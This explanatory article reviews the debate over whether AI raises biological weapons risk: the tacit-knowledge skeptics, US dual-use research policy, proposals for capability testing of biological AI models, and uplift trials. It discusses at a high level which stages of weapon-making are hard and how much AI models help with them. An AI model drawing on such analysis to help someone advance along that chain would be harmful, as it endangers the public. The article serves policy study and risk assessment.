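# Skeptics of AI biorisk and their case against extending dual-use oversight to AI models

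## What do the skeptics dispute, and what oversight do they oppose?

Biorisk is the risk that a biological agent, released by accident or on purpose, harms people, animals or the environment. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence raises this risk, chiefly by letting more people make biological weapons. In June 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the signatories as seeing "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers around biological weapons will erode.

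Some bioweapons scholars, AI researchers and open-source advocates think that warnings about AI biorisk go beyond the evidence. They also oppose a proposal, favored by several biosecurity researchers, to extend government oversight of dangerous laboratory research to AI models.

### Two ways AI might help

The claim that AI increases biological risk has two forms, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of an expert roundtable, distinguishes them by whom AI helps. A large language model (LLM) is a general AI model trained mainly on text, such as those behind chatbots. It might make it easier for people with little training to produce a harmful biological agent, by explaining methods and coaching them through problems. A biological tool is an AI model trained on biological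 data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological structures. It might help experts design an agent worse than any they could have made before.

Most of the early research was on chatbots, but a trial of novices using a chatbot provides little evidence of how much a protein-design model would help a skilled virologist. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

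The two threats are also merging. Pannu and colleagues saw early signs that LLMs could help people operate biological tools they would otherwise find too hard, and by July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published a brief on the subject, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A month later Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, for 14 targets. According to Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the company does not give general users access to protein design in its most capable model. Once a general model can run specialist software, a novice may be able to do some of what only experts could do before, and an argument that depends on treating the two threats separately becomes weaker.

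### Uplift, marginal risk and the biorisk chain

Uplift is how much using an AI model improves a person's ability to do a biological task. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model to one group of volunteers but not another and comparing the results.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as the internet, already allow. A chatbot may look impressive compared with having no tools, yet add almost nothing to what a search engine provides. Anthropic once used this kind of comparison in its own safety threshold, which Pannu and colleagues describe as a 25% gain in accuracy on advanced bioweapons questions over people using Google alone. That threshold measures the accuracy of answers but not how much harm better answers would lead to.

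Turning an AI model's answers into harm requires going through the biorisk chain, the sequence of stages from harmful intent, through design and production, to release of a biological agent. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides misuse into planning and physical stages so that policymakers can look for a safeguard at each. Batalis's institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adds in an explainer that a design made by AI is only a digital prediction and harms nobody until someone produces it. But it also points out that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts.

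Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the right instructions, then a 10% chance of producing the agent, then a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance of completing all three stages is 4.5%. A model that guarantees the attacker finds the instructions raises this only to 5%, while a model that doubles the chance of producing the agent raises it to 9%. A large uplift at an easy stage can therefore mean a small marginal risk, and much of the dispute is over which stages are hard and whether AI helps with them.

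### What the 2024 policy covered

U.S. rules for risky biology research apply mainly as conditions on research funding. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy on two kinds of work, dual-use research of concern (DURC) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), usually called the DURC/PEPP policy. Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results someone could also use to cause harm. It becomes "of concern" when the results could pose a significant threat with little or no modification. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential is one that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping existing immunity, to the point where it may threaten public health or national security.

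The policy sorted research into two categories, each with three tests, all of which a project had to meet. Category 1 research had to involve an agent or toxin on specified lists and be likely to produce one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and reviewers had to judge it dual-use research of concern. Category 2, for the most serious work, required a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, one of four outcomes or actions, and a reasonable expectation that the project would create an enhanced pathogen, or revive an extinct one, that might pose a significant threat.

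An outcome counted as "reasonably anticipated" if experts expected it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not need high confidence, though technically possible but highly unlikely outcomes did not count. Anyone who wants proof of harm before AI models come under oversight is therefore asking for stronger evidence than was required for overseeing laboratory research.

Review began with the principal investigator, who flagged the project when applying for funding. If the funding agency was inclined to support the project, a review committee at the scientist's institution decided its category, weighed its risks against its benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The agency had to approve the plan before the experiments of concern could begin. Category 2 work also went to a panel in the federal department, and a senior official made the final decision. A finding of concern therefore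 led to conditions and delay, and to refusal only if the benefits did not justify the risks. Scientists and institutions that ignored the process could lose their federal funding, including money for other life-science projects.

An institution that took federal money was also supposed to oversee its privately funded research in the same way. The government only strongly encouraged institutions that took none to do so. The rules therefore did not bind a private AI company with no federal life-science grants, whatever its models could do.

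The policy addressed in silico research, meaning research done only on a computer, in a single paragraph of voluntary guidance within a section on research outside its scope. The government encouraged institutions to oversee work that could lead to computational models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, regardless of who paid for it. It also encouraged them to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead at all, and consider how to share the results and data responsibly. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the internal rulebook of the research institute VAI, likewise treats in silico work as outside the policy, with oversight encouraged.

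The wording also fits only one of the two threats, because it describes biological tools. On a plain reading, even the voluntary advice did not cover an LLM that helps a beginner carry out known techniques, because the LLM designs nothing new.

### What is in force in December 2026

The policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but OSTP took more than fourteen months. The policy's status in the meantime was unclear. The order had called only for the policy to be revised or replaced, but the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*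 (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, already refers to it as "now rescinded".

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, is stricter on laboratories. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must first review any work that might fall under that definition. The policy also replaces the lists of agents that Category 1 was based on with a judgment about risk.

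The new policy requires less of computational research than the old one did. Purely computational research, including developing models and even using them to design novel agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". An entity of concern is, roughly, a country, or an institution or person abroad, that the government distrusts. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. Otherwise, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The one hard limit on computational work therefore depends on who the partners are, regardless of how capable the model is.

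This policy is in force as of December 2026 but is not yet fully implemented. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and research institutions have until then to set up review committees. Until the guidance and committees are in place, the executive order's suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research continues.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report to the Commerce Department any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. Pannu and colleagues note that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Extending federal dual-use policy to AI models, which skeptics oppose, is therefore still a proposal.

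### What the advocates of oversight want

Pannu and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon or Stanford, want to apply the scientific experience behind the laboratory rules to biological AI models. They define these as models trained on substantial quantities of biological data or capable of meaningfully manipulating such data. The second criterion could cover a general LLM that is good enough at biology.

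They would drop the lists of pathogens and test models for capabilities instead. For each category of worrying experiment in the 2024 policy, they would ask whether a model could help someone bring about that result. Developers would run standardized tests before release, starting with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Developers would also set in advance what score counts as too dangerous and what happens when a model reaches it. Possible responses include leaving certain data out of training, limiting access to approved users, and a government review of risks and benefits. Developers would disclose these requirements before training and testing the model.

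The proposal is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. It calls for "a scalpel rather than an ax" and says it would be extremely informative to find that most models lack the worrying capabilities. It also reports that only one of its own examples of such capabilities had been fully realized and scientifically validated. The hardest problem is confirming that a design produced by a model works, because someone has to build it, and building it may be the very experiment that the rules exist to prevent. Safe substitute tests are still in development.

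Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, go further and propose legislation. It would create a federal framework for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that, alone or in combination, exceed set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biosecurity risks before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set the testing standards. Companies that accepted independent audits and other safeguards could earn tax credits or some protection from liability. Another federal office would oversee biological datasets, with tighter access to the riskiest. In a separate paper, the Belfer Center suggests having licensed private auditors enforce safeguards in the most advanced models.

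The choice of threshold determines which developers are covered. A threshold based on computing power easily covers the big LLM developers but can miss biological tools altogether, since these take less computing power to train and often come from open-source projects, as *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out. A threshold based on capability would also cover a small academic model, but only if there is a reliable test for that capability.

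Some people who want safeguards also think the danger has not yet arrived. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 RAND report that calls for tiered access to the most sensitive biological data, told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She argues for acting before they are crossed.

### Three kinds of skeptic

The objections tend to run together, though they make different claims about the world and would need different evidence to defeat them.

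Advocates of open models and of light regulation mostly argue that regulating models is the wrong remedy. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a rule restricting access to approved users would effectively ban open-weight release. Some of these advocates also allege regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. One can hold this position and still accept that the risk is real, so more proof of uplift would not settle the dispute, which is about the burdens the rules would impose and whether controls elsewhere in the chain would work better. CSET does not oppose oversight as such, but it raises a related concern, warning that attention to AI alone may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity.

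Skeptics who have reviewed the evidence claim that the risk is unproven. The best-known review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin and colleagues, 2024), found the existing studies too thin and too speculative to support the warnings. Better research could overturn that finding. It also doesn't show that the risk is small, since a shortage of good studies is as compatible with a large danger as with a slight one. The finding is fairly consistent with the position of Pannu and colleagues, who want measurement first.

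The skeptics who say the risk is small, or at least much smaller than the warnings imply, are scholars of past weapons programs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the most prominent of them, argues that those programs depended on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people gain by practice or by working beside others and that is hard to write down. LLMs provide explicit knowledge, the kind that can be written in a protocol or formula. If she is right, chatbots help most at the stages that were never the obstacle. Her claim is the boldest the skeptics make and the easiest to test, because it predicts how people without laboratory training will do at lab work with help from a good model.

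## Does the need for hands-on knowledge keep AI from making bioweapons easier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet bioweapons programs. Several told her at first that terrorists could easily do what they had done. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking one Russian scientist to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple.

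Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that a program can have the right information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how it organizes and manages its people. In extracts from her 2014 book of the same main title, reproduced in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she writes that analysts borrowed their picture of the threat from nuclear weapons, where the hard part is getting the material. Biological materials and equipment have civilian uses and are easier to get, so analysts concluded that bioweapons must be easy to make. The historical record suggests that they are hard to make. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over sixty years, yet its work on engineered pathogens, the program's main focus in its last two decades, never got past the exploratory phase.

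### What a protocol leaves out

Scientists leave some of what they know unrecorded because they don't think to write it down, such as a small change made halfway through an experiment, and some of it can't be written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast that biologists say their cells look "happy" but can't explain to a newcomer what a happy cell looks like. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholars' reviews of the book, repeats her example of a controversial virus study that took ten years of preparation and four of research and filled eight pages in the journal *Science*.

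This tacit knowledge is also spread across several "reservoirs," Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, her later article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious, that others can learn only by working beside them for a long time. Teams develop communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organizations' habits of reasoning and ways of dividing work help or hinder people in learning from one another. An attacker who recruited one veteran of a weapons program would therefore gain only part of the program's knowledge.

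Anyone who acquires the knowledge must then adapt it to a new place. Water, reagents and equipment differ between laboratories, and the properties of some materials vary with the season. Skill with one agent also helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches agents has to start learning again.

Secrecy makes tacit skills harder to learn, because people learn them by working close together, talking freely and admitting mistakes, and covert programs discourage all three. Soviet authorities restricted contact between the parts of their program so that each person would know little about the whole, which caused serious trouble when they tried to scale up production. Harsh punishment for failure in the Soviet and Iraqi programs led staff to report fake results.

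### Stepnogorsk and Aum Shinrikyo

Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and handed production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, along with extensive protocols and samples of the agent. The staff there could not make the weapon, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, expertise and local environment took another three years of experiments. The plant took five years in all to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian original.

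The case is good evidence that documents and samples are not enough, since the staff had both and still needed the designers. It is weaker evidence about why they needed them. The designers may have brought skills that can't be taught in writing, or just facts missing from the documents. The Soviet Union could send the designers either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for AI, because a model that answers questions might supply missing facts but cannot supply practical skill.

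When the Soviet Union set up another institute, Vector, in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from the local university. Even they took about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans, who had started with no weapons expertise, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the closest of her cases to the kind of small group that worries governments today. It spent six years and about $10 million on two kinds of biological weapon and failed at every stage. Its staff were what she calls novices, people with a general education in the field but no specific or practical expertise. The group also lost tacit knowledge when security fears led it to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Yet the same cult carried out the 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway. That contrast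 fits her view that living organisms pose a difficulty that chemicals do not, because organisms change and react to how people handle them. However, Aum was a single group with a violent leadership, and its staff had no access to chatbots.

### What she concludes about AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s, people have claimed that one technology after another would let unskilled people make biological weapons. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative and sees the warnings about AI as its latest version. She argues that a novice cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is good or bad, and in recent experiments AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice have contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even correct advice is only explicit knowledge, which does not give the user laboratory skill or the experience to adjust for local conditions. Experts can judge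 the advice better, but they would still have to test it in the laboratory.

She also argues that turning an agent into a weapon requires producing it in quantity, keeping it stable and finding a way to spread it. Each of these stages takes different skills and exposes the organism to contamination. Both the American and Soviet programs had contamination problems that they could not always overcome. She complains that most assessments of new technology look only at whether it would help a lone actor or small group design an agent.

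Her point about errors is the one most likely to weaken as AI improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which language models beat 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. Advice that is right more often needs less checking. A novice can also learn from failure by asking the model what went wrong. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this with a website, which cannot give real-time help when an unfamiliar process goes badly. But this works only if the novice notices the right thing and can describe it, and someone who has never seen a healthy cell may not recognize an unhealthy one.

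### How long do the skills take to learn?

Scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio think the barrier looks high mainly because people treat very different skills as one thing. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
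| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to equipment, scale, organism or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, and say that much of the writing on tacit knowledge is about novices. But they argue that the simplest route to harm requires only foundational lab skills, which many people have. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

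Most people with a biology degree learned from teachers in working laboratories, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a covert group lacks that kind of instruction. The teenagers working at home are better evidence for SecureBio. The table itself partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since it allows months to years for adapting a protocol to local conditions, which took Stepnogorsk three years. The two sides roughly agree on how long the harder skills take but disagree about whether an attacker needs them. Outsiders can hardly check SecureBio's claim about the simplest route, because describing that route in public would be dangerous.

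A small experiment at Anthropic supports SecureBio's view. In 2024 the company gave eight people basic laboratory tasks, some with help from its model Claude and the others with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. The company acknowledged that such a small study of fairly basic tasks can't settle much, and it co-sponsored a larger one. The pilot also found no sign of uplift. If beginners can already manage a task with the internet, AI has little to add. A low skill barrier means that biorisk is higher than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, but not necessarily that AI has raised it.

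### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts should stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains, they count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily articulate it, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could put guidance on each into words.

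Brent and McKelvey's main example of a person succeeding without a teacher is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no real scientific training and relied heavily on the internet. His notes show that he chose between alternatives and repeatedly solved problems his instructions had not covered. Brent and McKelvey judge that his chemistry was more complex than the lab techniques used with animal viruses. As a test case, they also asked three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus, and they report that all three gave accurate guidance.

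Breivik is a strong counterexample to the idea that difficult technical work always requires an apprenticeship. He is weaker evidence about biology, since Aum Shinrikyo also managed a chemical attack but failed with living organisms. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and self-taught amateurs who fail are less likely to leave a record. In the test, the models described the steps accurately, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call further explicit knowledge. The test did not include a novice trying to carry out the steps.

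She also rejects the definition. She agrees that one form of tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but she objects to treating all of it as a collection of tips that better tools can turn into text. Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of a term, but AI's effect depends on how much of the missing knowledge that stops beginners could be written down. Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons, concluded in 2014 that information and communications technology was partly eroding some aspects of tacit knowledge. Language models should go further, because they can answer questions that manuals don't cover.

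SecureBio's argument and the RAND paper's are stronger when combined. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses muscle memory and sense memory, which text cannot convey, but SecureBio estimates that a beginner picks up the basic manual techniques in days or weeks. Expert judgment takes years to develop, but a model can put some of it into words. If both claims hold, AI helps most with the part that is slowest to learn. Getting a process to work in a particular place would still take trial and error, which advice can shorten but not replace.

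### Do the lessons of state programs apply to small groups?

Four of the five programs in the book belonged to governments, and the two largest were trying to equip armed forces. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, is also about what it takes to make a "militarily useful" weapon. An army wants a weapon that it can aim, that has predictable effects, and that doesn't endanger its own troops, but a terrorist may not care about any of that.

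The political scientist Jacques Hymans, reviewing the book for the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, wrote that it never defines success and that its own cases imply that weapons for mass killing are easier to make than weapons for the battlefield. In 1979 a secret military plant at Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 68 people died, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, and Hymans thinks the toll might have reached tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Yet by the book's account, large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon began only in the late 1980s. The book also counts the South African program as a failure, though Hymans notes that it did its main job, supplying assassination weapons.

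Hymans calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". The spores released at Sverdlovsk came from a plant backed by a superpower's resources. The accident shows that something far short of a finished military weapon can kill many people, but it doesn't show that a small group could make even that.

Some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's obstacles are smaller for small groups with limited aims. Coordinating stages and sharing communal knowledge are much harder for thousands of people at many sites than for three people in one room. Producing large quantities matters less when the planned attack is small, or when the agent is contagious and can spread by itself, as anthrax generally does not. Other obstacles remain for groups of any size. Organisms are just as unpredictable for an amateur, and she warns that scaling up is a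 critical stage even when a terrorist group wants only a few gallons. A small group also has fewer skills and no designers to call in for help, though a chatbot may partly make up for these gaps.

Her thesis still explains why rich programs with excellent scientists achieved so little, and why Aum failed to make a working biological weapon despite its money. It also gives good reason to doubt that a model's score on a biology test is much evidence of whether its users could finish a weapon. It is least reassuring about trained biologists with modest aims. In her book, she calls people with a relevant specialty but no weapons experience "sub-experts", and her argument implies that they could make better use of AI's advice than novices could. The virologists at Vector fit that description and still needed five years, but they were learning to make weapons for a state. Her cases don't show how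 long they would have needed to make something cruder.

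## Does the evidence show that AI raises the risk?

Aidan Peppin and twelve co-authors published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024 and presented it the next year at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They asked whether theories of how AI could raise biorisk were sound and whether researchers had robust ways to test them, and thought the research fell short on both counts. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility altogether.

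Four of the thirteen authors worked for AI developers (three at Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral AI), which have something to lose from new rules. But two of the four LLM studies they examined came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders warn about the danger, so both sides had commercial interests.

### The early studies

Soice and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots to three groups of three or four students without scientific training and had them plan a biological attack. They concluded that LLMs would put pandemic-class agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise could not measure how much risk the chatbots added. Mouton and colleagues (2024), at RAND, made that comparison by randomly assigning 45 people to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. They found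 no statistically significant difference between the plans. OpenAI (2024) ran a similar study with 100 people, half biologists with PhDs and half undergraduates, and also found no significant uplift. Anthropic (2024) reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully disclose its methods or whether the result was significant.

Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. Only the RAND and OpenAI studies clearly support that statement. A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly have produced the difference, not that there is no difference. In an invented trial with 20 people in each group, four succeed with a model and two without, so the success rate is twice as high with the model. Even if the model had no effect, chance would split six successes at least that unevenly about two times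 in three. A trial that small would usually miss a real doubling.

The models in all four studies are long out of date, and none of the studies involved laboratory work. According to the review, no known empirical study had connected information from an LLM to the later stages of the biorisk chain.

The authors considered biological tools brittle and short of data. Drug searches using protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's well-known model, gave worse results than searches using structures measured by experiment. Such models learn patterns and cannot account for conditions such as acidity or temperature. Biological data is also expensive to produce, and much of it is proprietary, so the authors expected progress to be slower and harder to predict than elsewhere in AI.

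### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the kind of experiment that the review had found missing (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone toward set goals, without protocols or teachers. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

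Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all the tasks.

| Estimate | Success with LLMs as a multiple of success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
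| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The first interval ranges from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it. Two more finishers in the LLM group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not increase novices' success fivefold, but poor evidence that they did not double it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

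The pooled model gives about an 85% chance that LLMs helped at all on a typical task. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it calls for some caution, but other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the LLM group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. LLM users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the last step of DNA assembly.

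The 55% is evidence against part of the tacit-knowledge thesis. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy is a standard example of a skill that people learn only from other people, yet more than half of the novices without AI kept their cells alive and growing. They did have videos, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that watching a demonstration can replace some of what a teacher provides.

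The trial may understate what AI can do for a determined person. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, and participants could not study outside the sessions. A member of the trial team, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), thinks the result suggests current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from test scores, but warns that users may be slow to learn how to get the most from AI. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project.

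### Missing skill or wrong advice?

Many readers took the trial as confirmation that hands-on skill was the obstacle, and the DNA assembly task seemed to show this most clearly. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way of joining them, which is purely computer work. Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials, and the trial's staff counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so the difficulty appeared to be in the laboratory work.

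Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) report that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

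Much of the failure happened before hands-on skill mattered, because the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Their finding challenges Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but it also supports her warning that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad.

If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to use a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the computer work right may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so better at the lab work too. Even among them, 17 failed. DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks, and few people managed to produce the virus either. The reanalysis makes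 it more likely that a new trial would find uplift, but it cannot replace one, because correcting an error in an old transcript doesn't show that a model would help anyone complete the work.

As of early December 2026, no group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. A METR writer wants such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but the writer considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

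### Uplift on paper

Studies of computer-based work find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

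This study and the Active Site trial both used models from about the middle of 2025. This study found a fourfold gain and the trial found no clear gain, because they measured different things. Batalis, the CSET researcher, argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that safety evaluations are experiments, and that their results support claims only about what they measured. A fourfold gain in correct answers is strong evidence of uplift in explicit knowledge, but weak evidence of how many people would finish a laboratory project.

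The evidence on experts comes from planning exercises. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Nobody seems to have run a controlled laboratory trial with experts, though experts can catch more of a model's mistakes than non-experts and may well gain more from it.

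Newer models still have trouble with the expert judgment needed to choose the next experiment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested five AI agents on 20 decision points from the records of real laboratories. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the knowledge they needed. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. The measure may be a little harsh, since a laboratory's decision is not always the only sensible one.

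### Biological tools since 2024

The review's description of biological tools as brittle has become outdated faster than its criticism of the LLM studies. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Someone has to make and test each design, so a higher success rate makes projects much cheaper and lets small teams afford work they once could not. Kaelber thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in worrying ways, but that AI cannot invent a virus from scratch or remove the need for supplies. General models have not replaced specialized ones either. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a study in which general DNA models did worse than specialized models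 at predicting gene activity.

The most publicized result concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a 2025 preprint published in *Science* in 2026, Samuel King and colleagues reported the first working phage genomes designed by generative AI. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the models produced about 700,000 candidate designs, using a well-studied phage as the example. The researchers built 285 of them, and 16 worked. Some of the 16 infected bacteria more effectively than the original phage.

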